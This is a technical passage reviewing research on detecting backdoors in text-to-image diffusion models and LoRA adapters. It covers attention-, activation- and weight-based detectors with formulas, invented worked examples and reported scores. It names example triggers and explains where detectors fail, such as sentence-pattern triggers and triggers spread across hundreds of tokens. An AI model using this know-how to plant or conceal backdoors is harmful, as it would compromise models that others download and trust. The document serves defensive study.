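where F sets how quickly each token settles down, A holds the links between tokens and c sets how much the links matter. DAA-S solves the equation numerically and then compares the end token's change of state with the other tokens' changes, much as DAA-I does with the maps.

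| Attack | AUC of DAA-I | AUC of DAA-S |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Sentence patterns | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| EvilEdit | 78.1% | 80.2% |
| BadT2I, object version | 60.4% | 61.3% |

The sentence-pattern result is the most impressive, because the attack by Zhang and colleagues has no trigger word. The result for BadT2I is not much better than guessing. The end token seems to be the right token to examine, since average AUC fell to about 65% when the researchers used the start token instead.

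However, DAA's steps and thresholds were chosen using triggered prompts from the same five attacks it was tested on, with four backdoors per attack used for choosing them and two others for testing. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model would have to rely on thresholds from known attacks, and these may not work for that model.

In the DAA experiments, for example, T2IShield's FTT had an AUC of 94% on sentence patterns, so its scores separated triggered prompts from clean ones well. But its F1 score was below 1%, because nearly all the triggered prompts fell on the clean side of the threshold of 2.5.

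### Disturbing the attention on purpose

T2IShield and DAA observe a model as it runs normally. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, describe a detector called SET that interferes with the attention and measures the reaction. SET multiplies the match scores S between image regions and tokens by a factor λ before the softmax:

R(λ) = softmax(λS) · V

A factor λ below 1 spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, and a factor above 1 concentrates it on the strongest match. SET uses factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20, and measures the mean squared difference between each output R(λ) and the normal output R(1).

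A small example shows why a trigger might react differently. With one image region and two tokens whose values are 1 and 0, the output is the share of attention that goes to the first token.

| Lead of the first token's score | Normal output | Output at λ = 0.2 | Output at λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary word) | 0.73 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 4 (dominant trigger) | 0.98 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Weakening the attention changes the trigger's output by 0.29 and the ordinary word's by 0.18. Strengthening it changes the ordinary word's output by 0.27 but the trigger's by only 0.02, because the trigger already had almost all the attention. An attack that works differently could produce the opposite pattern. SET therefore assumes only that triggered prompts react unusually, not that they react more strongly.

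To learn what is usual, SET collects the differences for 1,000 clean prompts over all the chosen factors, several layers and the first five denoising steps. A small neural network turns each prompt's differences into a point, and training draws the points towards a fixed centre c. It minimises

R² + (1 / νN) · sum of max(0, ‖zᵢ − c‖² − R²)

Here R is the radius of a sphere around c, zᵢ is the point for prompt i, N is the number of prompts and ν sets how many of them may lie outside. SET flags any new prompt whose point falls outside the sphere, and it needs no triggered examples.

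Li and colleagues also give a theorem showing that, for factors close to 1, the average difference grows as Γ(λ − 1)². If Γ differs between clean and triggered prompts, so do their average differences. But the theorem assumes that Γ differs and doesn't prove that a backdoor causes this. It also doesn't cover factors as far from 1 as 7 or 20, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

SET's AUC was at least 99.6% for Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I. It was 92.9% for sentence patterns and 83.4% for EvilEdit, but the accuracy of SET's decisions was only 65% for each of these two. The sphere was therefore a poor boundary in both cases, even though the scores separated the prompts fairly well.

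A more serious problem appeared when the researchers changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard, with 1,000 clean prompts | 95.1% |
| 600 clean prompts | 37.8% |
| 800 clean prompts | 61.8% |
| 1,200 clean prompts | 44.5% |
| 1,500 clean prompts | 70.1% |
| Only factors below 1 | 34.3% |
| Only factors above 1 | 77.6% |
| No scaling of self-attention, which links image regions to one another | 33.8% |

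Li and colleagues suggest that too few clean prompts represent normal behaviour poorly and too many add variety that enlarges the sphere. This might explain a gradual decline, but not a fall from 95% to worse than guessing after adding 200 prompts, followed by a partial recovery. The standard settings probably suit these particular tests, and a defender with no triggered prompts could not tell which settings work on a new model. The 95.1% is therefore weak evidence of how SET would perform in practice.

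### Masking one word at a time

NaviT2I, the detector by Zhai and colleagues, measures activity throughout the denoiser instead of only in cross-attention. It replaces one word of the prompt with a blank token and checks how much the activity changes. Masking part of a trigger should switch off the backdoor and so cause an unusually large change.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the denoiser for one step with the full prompt and record the output of every layer.
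2. Mask one token, run the same step from the same starting noise, and record the outputs again. Repeat this for every token except very common words such as "a" and "on".
3. For each masked token, add up the average absolute change in each layer and divide the total by the distance between the two prompts' text vectors.
4. Divide the largest of these ratios by the average of the ordinary ones, leaving out the top quarter.

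In symbols, the ratio for token k and the score for the whole prompt are

Vₖ = (change in activity) / (change in text vectors)

score = largest Vₖ / average of the Vₖ below the 75th percentile

For convolutional layers, NaviT2I first averages each channel over the image, so a shift in position alone has little effect. Step 3 includes the division because removing an important word changes the picture more than removing a minor one, even when neither is a trigger. A trigger stands out because it changes the activity far more than its effect on the text vectors would suggest.

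Zhai and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "mignneko A street sign on city with tall buildings", in which "mignneko" is a two-token VillanDiffusion trigger. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

| Masked token | Change in activity | Change in text vectors | Ratio | Ratio without the trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mign | 4.8 | 4.0 | 1.20 | |
| neko | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.90 | |
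| street | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| sign | 0.9 | 6.0 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| city | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| tall | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| buildings | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Masking "mign" leaves "neko" on its own, which doesn't trigger the backdoor, so the activity changes sharply. Masking "neko" has much the same effect. Masking "street" changes little, because the model still generates the attacker's image. The two trigger tokens make up the top quarter. The largest ratio is 1.20 and the five ratios outside the top quarter average 0.10, so the score is 1.20 / 0.10 = 12. Without the trigger, the largest ratio is 0.28 and those outside the top quarter average 0.18, so the score is about 1.6.

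NaviT2I sets its threshold at the average score of some clean prompts plus 1.2 standard deviations. If clean scores average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is 2.6, and only the prompt with the trigger exceeds it. This threshold is fairly low, since about 11.5% of clean prompts would exceed it if clean scores followed a bell curve.

| Attack | AUC of NaviT2I |
|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole-prompt and attribute versions | 99.9%, 99.8% |
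| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" and "mignneko" | 98.9%, 99.9% |
| Personalization attack | 99.8% |
| BadT2I, zero-width space | 97.0% |
| BadT2I, "I like this photo." | 89.7% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 85.5% |

These results are much better than UFID's or T2IShield's in the same tests, especially for BadT2I, whose target is only a small patch. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer as its denoiser, AUC was 99.9% for the whole-prompt version of Rickrolling and 82.8% for the attribute version.

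Using only the first denoising step has a theoretical justification. Zhai and colleagues prove that, for an ideally trained denoiser, the predictions for two different prompts can differ by at most an amount proportional to

exp(−1 / (2σ²))

where σ is the noise level. This is 0.61 at a noise level of 1 but only 0.0003 at 0.25, so the prompt matters mainly at the start. They also switched between a triggered and a clean prompt during a single generation. The final image followed whichever prompt came first, even when it controlled fewer steps.

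A real backdoored denoiser isn't ideally trained, though, and some triggers seem to act later in denoising. In tests for another detector, Backdoor Sentinel, NaviT2I had an AUC of only 66% against a version of the personalization attack. That version disturbed the predicted noise slightly in the early steps and much more in the middle or later ones.

NaviT2I also depends on one word standing out. Zhai and colleagues argue that it can handle triggers of several words because attackers normally want the backdoor to stay off unless every word is present. But Liu and Zhang found that in adapters, most fragments of a trigger worked by themselves. If "cool" alone can set off a backdoor, masking "car" will not switch it off, and the change in activity that NaviT2I relies on may be smaller.

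Sentence patterns pose a different problem. Masking almost any word breaks the pattern, so many words may produce a large change and none will stand out. This may be why NaviT2I's AUC against sentence patterns was only 55% in SET's tests. Zhai and colleagues tried a trigger without fixed words, a biblical style of writing, but their backdoor worked only 28.5% of the time and also activated on 16.3% of clean prompts. They concluded that such triggers were hard to plant in a denoiser. Sentence-pattern attacks and SemBD have since proved far more reliable.

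### Checking whether object words keep their meaning

GrainPS, the method in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, also examines one word at a time, but it uses the keys and values that cross-attention calculates from the text, without starting to generate an image. In a clean model, "beautiful cat" and "cat" have similar keys and values, since both describe a cat. If the model has an EvilEdit backdoor, adding "beautiful" moves them towards those of a zebra.

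Xu and colleagues use a grammar program to find the object words in a prompt, then pair every word with every object word. In "a beautiful cat near a store", the pairs include "beautiful cat" and "near store". For each pair, GrainPS calculates the cosine similarity between the keys and values of the pair and those of the object word alone, then averages it over all cross-attention layers.

Some harmless words also change an object a great deal. A "motorcycle store" isn't much like a store in general. GrainPS therefore subtracts the similarity that BERT, a separate language model, finds between the same two phrases:

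alignment = similarity in cross-attention − similarity in BERT

The numbers in this example are again invented:

| Pair and object word | Cross-attention | BERT | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "motorcycle store" and "store" | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| "beautiful cat" and "cat", clean model | 0.88 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| "beautiful cat" and "cat", backdoored model | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.40 |

An alignment below −0.29 adds to the modifying word's count, and adds twice as much if the two words are next to each other in the prompt. GrainPS flags the prompt when a word's count exceeds a limit, which Xu and colleagues set at 2, and identifies that word as the likely trigger. It therefore doesn't need a separate search for the trigger like T2IShield's.

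The threshold of −0.29 came from the lowest 5% of scores on 1,000 clean prompts. It varied little with the number of prompts, staying between −0.291 and −0.275 for sets of ten to 10,000. This stability is reassuring, particularly compared with SET.

| Attack | Triggered prompts caught | Flags that were correct | F1 score for finding the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 94.5% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
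| VillanDiffusion | 92.0% | 94.2% | 93.1% |
| Personalization attack | 86.9% | 91.0% | 87.5% |
| EvilEdit | 90.6% | 84.0% | 83.6% |

T2IShield caught only 15% of triggered prompts for the personalization attack and 33% for EvilEdit in these tests. GrainPS's EvilEdit results imply that it mistakenly stopped about 17% of clean prompts. The comparison with BERT helped most for EvilEdit, raising the F1 score for finding the trigger from 79% to 84%.

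All four attacks change the whole picture or its main object, which is the kind of change GrainPS looks for. A backdoor that adds a patch could leave the keys and values of "dog" close to normal. GrainPS also cuts the prompt into pairs, which would destroy a sentence pattern or SemBD's combination of subject, action, object and scene. Xu and colleagues didn't test any of these three cases.

### Watching the path from noise to picture

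Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, found that the denoiser's noise predictions usually change smoothly from one step to the next, but jump at certain steps when a backdoor is active. (This is a different team from T2IShield's.) Their explanation is that the trigger pushes the image off its normal path and towards the attacker's target. They measure

change at step t = mean squared difference between ε̂ₜ and ε̂ₜ₋₁

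The detector, TNC-Detect, is meant for an outside auditor who can't see the model's weights, such as a government agency or a platform that offers many companies' models. The company running the generator gives the auditor a log of the predicted noise, along with the logs for 500 clean prompts. The auditor has to trust that these logs are genuine.

From the clean logs, TNC-Detect calculates the average change μₜ and standard deviation σₜ at each step. It flags a prompt if the change at any step it checks exceeds

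μₜ + kₜσₜ

The multiplier kₜ is 2.5 where clean prompts vary most and rises to 6 where they vary least. Suppose the change for clean prompts averages 0.010 at an early step, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and 0.003 at a later step, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. The limits are 0.015 and 0.006, so a change of 0.007 would be normal at the early step but suspicious at the later one. The multiplier has to be high because the detector checks many steps, and each check could raise a false alarm.

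| Attack | AUC on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | AUC on SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, zero-width space | 96.7% | 96.6% |
| BadT2I, sentence | 95.8% | 91.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | 100% | Not tested |
| Personalization attack | 81.3% | 76.1% |
| EvilEdit | 80.4% | 65.3% |

On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Wang and colleagues had to measure changes in the half-finished image instead, because that model doesn't predict noise in the same way. Their method had an AUC of 83% and 92% on the two BadT2I triggers, while NaviT2I scored 50.5% on both. This makes NaviT2I's good results on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a model from the same family, look less general, although the attacks were different.

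TNC-Detect is sensitive to the guidance scale, an ordinary user setting that controls how strongly the prompt influences the picture and also changes the size of the predicted noise. Detection got much worse when the clean logs came from a scale of 7.5 and users chose another value, although the backdoor worked at every scale tested. Separate clean logs for each setting solve the problem, but the company then has to record the setting with every prompt.

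Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, combine several of these signals. Their September 2026 detector, NDDL, summarises each step with a short list of numbers rₜ. They describe the attention maps (for example, how concentrated the attention is), the half-finished image and the predicted noise. A small model G, trained only on clean prompts, predicts how the list will change:

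predicted rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + G(rₜ, t)

NDDL uses the prediction error to measure how suspicious a prompt is. It averages the error over short stretches of the generation and takes the highest average as the score, because averaging over the whole generation could hide a brief disturbance. To find the trigger in a flagged prompt, it tries replacing each word with several words that carry little meaning and checks which replacement lowers the score most.

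The paper also works out when this should succeed. If G's error on normal changes is at most η, a clean prompt's error never exceeds η at any step. If a backdoor shifts the next list by δ, the error is at least ‖δ‖ − η. The backdoor's error is therefore certain to be above the clean range only if ‖δ‖ is more than twice η. With η at 0.1, a shift of 0.3 produces an error of at least 0.2, which is higher than any clean prompt's. A shift of 0.15 might produce an error of only 0.05, which is within the clean range.

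By learning normal behaviour, the defender avoids having to guess what an attack will look like. But strange, harmless prompts may also be hard to predict, so the variety of the clean prompts matters a lot. Li and colleagues test NDDL on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and two models with transformer denoisers against diverse attacks, including MasqLoRA's "cool car" adapter, and report effective detection.

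### What a defender needs to have

| Detector | What it reads or changes | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Attention maps | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| DAA | Attention maps | Clean versions of the triggered prompts | Prompts from four backdoors for each attack |
| SET | Attention scores and outputs | 1,000 | None |
| NaviT2I | Outputs of all layers | A small set | None |
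| GrainPS | Text encoder, keys and values | 1,000, though ten gave a similar threshold | None |
| Backdoor Sentinel | Log of predicted noise | 500 | None |
| NDDL | Attention maps, half-finished image and predicted noise | A limited set | None |

Ordinary photo captions work as clean prompts, but triggered prompts are much harder to get. The defender first has to build or obtain backdoored models, and the examples then cover only attacks the defender already knows.

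If a trigger is a common word like "sportswear", some of the prompts assumed to be clean may contain it. A few triggered prompts among a thousand would hardly change an average, so this is a minor problem for most of the methods.

All of these detectors except Backdoor Sentinel need the model's weights, which anyone who has downloaded a base model and an adapter already has.

### Signals that newer attacks weaken

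Like UFID's image comparison, T2IShield's attention signal depends on the trigger taking over the whole prompt. EvilEdit's "beautiful cat" changes the cat, but the other words still affect the image normally, so their attention maps stay different from one another. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* points out that some newer triggers produce neither consistent images nor consistent attention.

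Later detectors catch some of what T2IShield misses, but most still have difficulty with EvilEdit. DAA-S, SET, NaviT2I and Backdoor Sentinel all have reported AUCs between 80% and 86% on EvilEdit, compared with at least 98.9% on VillanDiffusion.

It is also hard to say which detector is best, because the papers contradict one another. The table shows AUCs for the same detector and attack in experiments by four teams:

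| Detector and attack | NaviT2I's paper | DAA's paper | SET's paper | Backdoor Sentinel's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield's CDA, BadT2I | 62% | 50% | 99.8% | 51% |
| T2IShield's CDA, sentence patterns | Not tested | 81% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| DAA-S, BadT2I | Not tested | 61% | 97% | Not tested |
| NaviT2I, EvilEdit | 85.5% | Not tested | 71% | 75% |
| NaviT2I, personalization attack | 99.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 66% |

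Some of these differences come from how the tests were set up. BadT2I has several targets, and DAA used one that swaps objects, while NaviT2I used a patch. NaviT2I also kept only the EvilEdit and personalization prompts on which the backdoor worked. When a trigger fails, the model behaves normally, so including such prompts would make a detector look worse.

The 5.5% is stranger because it is so far below 50%. CDA's scores clearly distinguished sentence patterns from clean prompts, but in the wrong direction. The choice of clean prompts may have mattered. The DAA paper made each clean prompt from a triggered one, which kept the content the same. Random captions also differ from triggered sentences in length and grammar, which can affect attention maps even without a backdoor.

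A defender should therefore give more weight to results that several teams have reproduced, such as NaviT2I's good detection of VillanDiffusion, than to any single average. None of the papers reports results for its own detector on SemBD.

T2IShield, GrainPS and NDDL can identify the trigger in a flagged prompt, but only after someone has entered a prompt that contains it. GrainPS comes closest to avoiding this requirement because it works on pairs of words and needs no image, so a defender could in principle make up the pairs. However, combining 49,408 tokens with 1,000 object words would give about 49 million pairs, and Xu and colleagues tested the method only on complete prompts.

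## Measuring an adapter's response to every word in the vocabulary

GrainPS compares "beautiful cat" with "cat" inside a suspect model, but it relies on a separate language model, BERT, to judge how similar the two phrases should be. Someone inspecting an adapter can use the base model as a better reference, because running both phrases with and without the adapter shows what the adapter changed.

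A defender knows the exact change to every weight, ΔW = BA, because the adapter file contains both matrices. Multiplying a layer's ΔW by a token's text vector gives the adapter's effect on that token in that layer, so the defender can score all 49,408 tokens in the vocabulary without generating an image.

A full checkpoint allows the same calculation only if the defender knows which model it started from and has a clean copy to subtract.

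### Comparing "car" with "cool car"

The simplest use of this advantage comes from the team that designed the MasqLoRA attack. Lyu and colleagues call it systematic semantic probing. The defender takes the adapter's main concept, such as a car, and pairs it with common phrases that contain it. For each pair, they measure the similarity in the base model, measure it again with the adapter loaded, and calculate

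drop = similarity in the base model − similarity with the adapter

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Phrase compared with "car" | Base model | With the adapter | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red car" | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| "old car" | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| "cool car" | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

A harmless car adapter may shift all three phrases a little because it has learned to draw a particular car. A backdoor that turns "cool car" into a cat has to separate that phrase from "car" without changing the others.

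In an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Lyu and colleagues found that a clean adapter stayed close to the base model, while a backdoored one had what they call a "cliff-like drop" at the word "cool" in both the text encoder and the denoiser. They give no threshold or detection rates, so the experiment demonstrates the method but doesn't test it as a detector.

The probe also depends on a good list of phrases. Lyu and colleagues expect attackers to prefer common words to obscure symbols, so they would focus on everyday words related to the adapter's main concept. This suits a trigger like "cool car", but PoisonLoRA's secret keys are strings such as "pwd=234", which such a list would be unlikely to include. The defender also has to know the main concept, and Qiu and colleagues point out that an uploader's description can be incomplete or misleading.

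TokenScanner, which Liu and Zhang published in September 2026, avoids the list by scanning the whole vocabulary.

### Why training leaves a mark on the trigger

Liu and Zhang start from the observation that an adapter tends to respond more strongly to a word that appears in a large share of its training prompts than to unrelated words. This happens because of how training changes a weight matrix.

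Suppose a training prompt gives a layer the text vector h, and the layer's output has an error g. One training step changes the weights by −ηghᵀ, where η is a small step size. After many steps the total change is

ΔW = −η(g₁h₁ᵀ + g₂h₂ᵀ + ...)

To find the effect on some token with text vector u, multiply both sides by u:

ΔWu = −η[g₁(h₁ · u) + g₂(h₂ · u) + ...]

Each step therefore contributes in proportion to how well its text vector lined up with u. If a trigger keeps appearing with the same target, the contributions it gets point in roughly the same direction and add up. An unrelated word gets small contributions in mixed directions, which largely cancel.

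For example, suppose all text vectors have length 1 and each training step with the trigger moves the output by 0.01 in the same direction. After 30 such steps, the response to the trigger is 0.30. The same steps produce a response of 0.24 to a token whose cosine similarity to the trigger is 0.8, even if that token never appeared in training, and no response to a token whose vector is at right angles to the trigger's.

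The formula isn't exact for a LoRA adapter, because training adjusts A and B separately. But each step changes A by multiples of the same text vectors, so the tendency is the same.

This argument also applies beyond backdoors. An activation word that appears in every training caption leaves the same kind of mark in the weights as a backdoor trigger, which is the main difficulty for any detector based on the weights.

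Other work confirms that an adapter's weights reveal a lot about what it was trained to generate. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* used a simple classifier to predict an adapter's subject from the strongest direction in its weight change, with an AUC of 95%. The same direction did not reveal the adapter's rank, learning rate or optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), so the classifier detected content rather than training settings. Qiu and colleagues found that prompts more closely aligned with an adapter's weights were much more likely to produce consistent images that differed from the base model's.

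TokenScanner uses all of ΔW, whereas the search method SCOPE uses only the two strongest directions in each layer. SCOPE could therefore miss a trigger that appears in fewer captions than the adapter's main subject.

### Scoring one token

TokenScanner puts each token into fixed prompt templates and gets its text vector from the base model's encoder. For the denoiser, it then calculates

denoiser score = median over layers of ‖ΔWₖh‖ × ‖ΔWᵥh‖

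where ΔWₖ and ΔWᵥ are the changes to the key and value matrices in cross-attention. Multiplying the two sizes favours tokens for which the adapter changes both the key and the value.

Using the median prevents a single layer from determining the score. Suppose one token's products in three layers are 4, 6 and 6, and another's are 0.2, 0.3 and 30. The second token has a higher average (10.2 against 5.3) but a much lower median (0.3 against 6).

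If the adapter changes the text encoder, TokenScanner measures how far each token's vector moves:

text encoder score = ‖h(adapter) − h(base)‖

These two scores correspond to two ways in which an adapter can change a token's key. The full change is

ΔWₖh(adapter) + Wₖ[h(adapter) − h(base)]

The first term comes from the altered denoiser and the second from the altered text encoder. TokenScanner approximates the first by using the base model's text vector, so it can examine each part of the adapter separately.

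The query matrices are not scored, which makes sense because queries come from the half-finished image. Chen and colleagues' test of PEFTGuard, a classifier trained directly on adapter weights, supports this choice. PEFTGuard did no better than guessing when given only the query weights of PoisonLoRA adapters. With the key weights alone, it was 84% accurate on the targets it had been trained to recognise.

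### Turning 49,408 scores into one

A list of token scores doesn't yet show whether the adapter has a backdoor, since some token always comes first. TokenScanner checks how sharply the highest scores stand out:

ratio = sum of the top a scores / sum of the top 4a scores

The standard setting is a = 5, so the formula divides the sum of the top five scores by the sum of the top 20. If all 20 scores are equal, the ratio is 5/20 = 0.25, its lowest possible value. If five tokens score 10 and the next fifteen score 1, the ratio is 50/65 = 0.77.

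Doubling every score leaves the ratio unchanged, which matters because an adapter trained for longer or on more images may respond more strongly to everything. Liu and Zhang also tried using the highest score, or the average of the top five, instead of the ratio. These versions caught more backdoored adapters, including all the VillanDiffusion ones. But the VillanDiffusion adapters were trained on much more data than the public clean adapters and had higher scores overall, so the simpler measures could have been detecting the amount of data. They kept the ratio, although it caught fewer backdoored adapters.

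To decide which ratios are suspicious, TokenScanner converts each one to a percentile among ratios of the same kind from clean reference adapters, since denoiser and text encoder ratios may have different normal ranges. A ratio of 0.60 might be higher than 95% of the clean denoiser ratios but only 70% of the clean text encoder ratios. The standard threshold is the 90th percentile.

This calibration uses no backdoored adapters. PEFTGuard, by contrast, learned from 200 clean and 200 poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues then tested it on 100 adapters, half of them clean, for each comparison:

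| Weights given to PEFTGuard | Accuracy, same target as in training | Accuracy, different target |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 84% | 78% |
| Values | 84% | 74% |
| Keys and values | 76% | 62% |
| Queries | 50% | 50% |

In the first three rows, PEFTGuard detected every poisoned adapter, so all its mistakes were false alarms. An accuracy of 78% therefore means it flagged 44% of the clean adapters. The results also got worse when the attacker's target was new, as it normally is for someone inspecting an unfamiliar file.

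### A trigger that spread over 900 tokens

The ratio relies on only a few tokens standing out, but that assumption failed in one of Liu and Zhang's tests on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, two generators with transformer denoisers.

The tests of TokenScanner used four triggers: the string "sks", the password-like "pass=9071", a Cyrillic letter and a Greek one. With the standard setting and a 10% false positive rate, TokenScanner detected every backdoored adapter for all the triggers except "pass=9071". For those three, it also ranked a trigger token in the top five every time.

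The "pass=9071" backdoor raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring tokens. TokenScanner missed backdoors with this trigger because the top five scores were no longer much higher than the next fifteen. Raising the parameter *a* to 1,000 restored the detection rate to 100%.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a backdoor gives some tokens a score of 10 and all the others score 1.

| Tokens that score 10 | Ratio with a = 5 | Ratio with a = 1,000 |
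|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 900 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With 900 high-scoring tokens, all of the top 20 score 10, so the ratio is the same as if nothing stood out. With a = 1,000, the top 1,000 scores add up to 9,100 and the top 4,000 add up to 12,100, so the ratio is 0.75.

The larger setting has the opposite weakness. It reduces the ratio for a five-token trigger from 0.77 to 0.26, barely above the minimum. A defender doesn't know in advance how far a trigger has spread, so neither setting is safe to use alone.

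Scanning with several values of a and flagging an adapter if any ratio is unusual can raise the false alarm rate. If two values each flag 10% of clean adapters, together they flag between 10% and 20%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Liu and Zhang chose a = 5 because it gave the best balance on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and they note that other tokenizers and generators may need a different value.

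### Results on 1,680 adapters

The main test of TokenScanner used 840 backdoored adapters from seven attack settings and 840 clean adapters that people had made for ordinary use. The scanner's AUC was 95.96%. At the standard threshold, it detected 96.55% of the backdoored adapters, missing 29, and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones, or 92 adapters.

The stricter 95th-percentile threshold reduced false alarms to 44 but increased missed backdoors to 132, which means 103 backdoored adapters scored between the two thresholds. Their scores were unusual but not extreme, so a small change in the reference collection could change many of the decisions.

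TokenScanner was better at finding the trigger. Its top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 89.40% of the 840 backdoored adapters, and at least one of its top five did in 99.40%, or all but five adapters.

At least 24 of the 29 missed backdoors must therefore have had a trigger token in the top five, even though the scan did not flag their adapters as suspicious. A defender who tested the top five tokens of every adapter, flagged or not, might have found these backdoors, but would have had far more images to check.

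The trigger results may understate how useful the candidates are, because a neighbouring token doesn't count as a hit but may still activate the backdoor and show the defender the attacker's picture.

The scanner will probably do somewhat worse in practice, because the only published results so far come from the researchers who designed it. They also chose its settings while working with known attacks, although the threshold depends only on clean adapters.

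### Checking for shortcuts

A detector can do well in a test for the wrong reason. For example, the backdoored adapters may all have the same rank or an unusual number of training steps, and the detector may respond to that instead of to the backdoor.

Detectors that use the overall size of the weights can fail when the adapter's rank or the base model changes. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested one on adapters for language models. It separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly at rank 16, but the same threshold missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. On a larger base model, the AUC fell from 100% to 65%.

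Liu and Zhang checked for such shortcuts by training clean adapters with the same settings as the backdoored ones. They made 120 for each attack setting except PoisonLoRA's secret key, which doesn't come from an ordinary training run they could copy. TokenScanner flagged none of the clean adapters.

This is good evidence that the scanner doesn't just recognise the attackers' training settings. It also shows that the 10.95% false positive rate depends on the kind of clean adapter. Public adapters vary much more than the controls, and some were probably trained with the same activation word in every caption, which would make a few tokens stand out.

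A harder control would be a harmless adapter trained on the trigger word as often as the backdoored one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a control language model that was trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but did not learn the backdoor. In several cases, the weight comparison still ranked the trigger high. A high rank therefore shows that a model has learned to respond to a word, but the defender must test the word to see whether it activates a backdoor.

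### Correcting for words that always score high

A token may also rank high because nearly every adapter for that base model responds to it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) measured this in language models by ranking the whole vocabulary by how strongly the weight change acted on each token. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the raw scores measured had nothing to do with a backdoor.

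Khilar's solution is to compare each token with its own scores in clean models:

standard score = (score in the suspect model − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores

Suppose one token scores 3.0 in the suspect model and averages 2.9 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Another scores 2.0 in the suspect model and averages 1.0 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first token has the higher raw score, but its standard score is only 0.2, compared with 5 for the second.

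With this correction, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Without the correction, it recovered nothing. Khilar also found that rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed false alarms, which supports Liu and Zhang's use of a ratio.

TokenScanner uses reference adapters to set a normal range for the whole adapter's ratio. Standardising each token's score as well might remove words that score high in every adapter, but it would not remove an unusual activation word, which scores high only in its own adapter. It could also improve trigger detection only slightly, because TokenScanner already ranks a trigger token in the top five almost every time.

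Khilar's experiments used full models instead of adapters. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the mark showed which word the model had learned but did not cause the backdoor. The method also failed against attackers who knew exactly what it measured.

### Neighbouring tokens

The formula for ΔWu helps explain why most of a trigger's neighbouring tokens could set off the backdoor in Liu and Zhang's tests. A token that resembles the trigger produces a large part of the trigger's response. Many of these neighbours were related to the trigger in meaning, spelling or word form.

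This usually helps a single-token scan, but a backdoor with too many neighbours can hide from the ratio, as "pass=9071" did.

Which neighbours work is hard to predict. Lelle trained a language-model adapter with the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, and then tried other phrases:

| Phrase | How often it set off the backdoor |
|---|---|
| The original trigger | 100% |
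| Other RFC references with a section number | 96% |
| RFC references without a section number | 90% |
| References to other standards, such as ISO and NIST, with a section number | 17% |
| A section number alone | 5% |

The adapter had mostly learned to respond to "RFC", although a person might have expected it to learn the general form of a technical reference. On a different base model, an adapter trained with the same trigger learned to respond to "per" instead. A defender could easily be wrong about which words are similar enough to a trigger, and scanning the whole vocabulary avoids having to guess.

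The number of neighbours also depends on how thoroughly the adapter has learned the backdoor. In Lelle's experiments, weakly trained backdoors responded to the exact trigger about half the time and to other RFC references much less often. As the backdoors became more reliable, this difference almost disappeared. A reliable backdoor may therefore be easier to find through its neighbours than one that works only occasionally.

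Lelle also tested "system override authorized by admin token A7X", a trigger made mostly of ordinary words. The adapter with this trigger learned a combination of words, and no other kind of phrase in the test activated it. If an image adapter learned a trigger this way, each token might produce only a modest response on its own, and a scan of single tokens would have less to find. Liu and Zhang's results suggest that this was uncommon in the attacks they tested.

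### What a flag is worth

Suppose a sharing site scans 1,000 new adapters and ten have backdoors, the same 1% rate as in the earlier example. On average, TokenScanner would catch 9.66 of the ten and flag about 108 clean adapters, so again only about 8% of the flagged adapters would be backdoored.

It helps to calculate this with odds. Before the scan, the odds that an adapter has a backdoor are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by

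true positive rate / false positive rate = 0.9655 / 0.1095 = 8.8

The scan raises the odds of a backdoor almost ninefold, to 8.8 to 99, but a backdoor was so unlikely to begin with that the adapter is still probably clean. The stricter threshold multiplies the original odds by 16 instead, which is still far too little to make a backdoor more likely than not.

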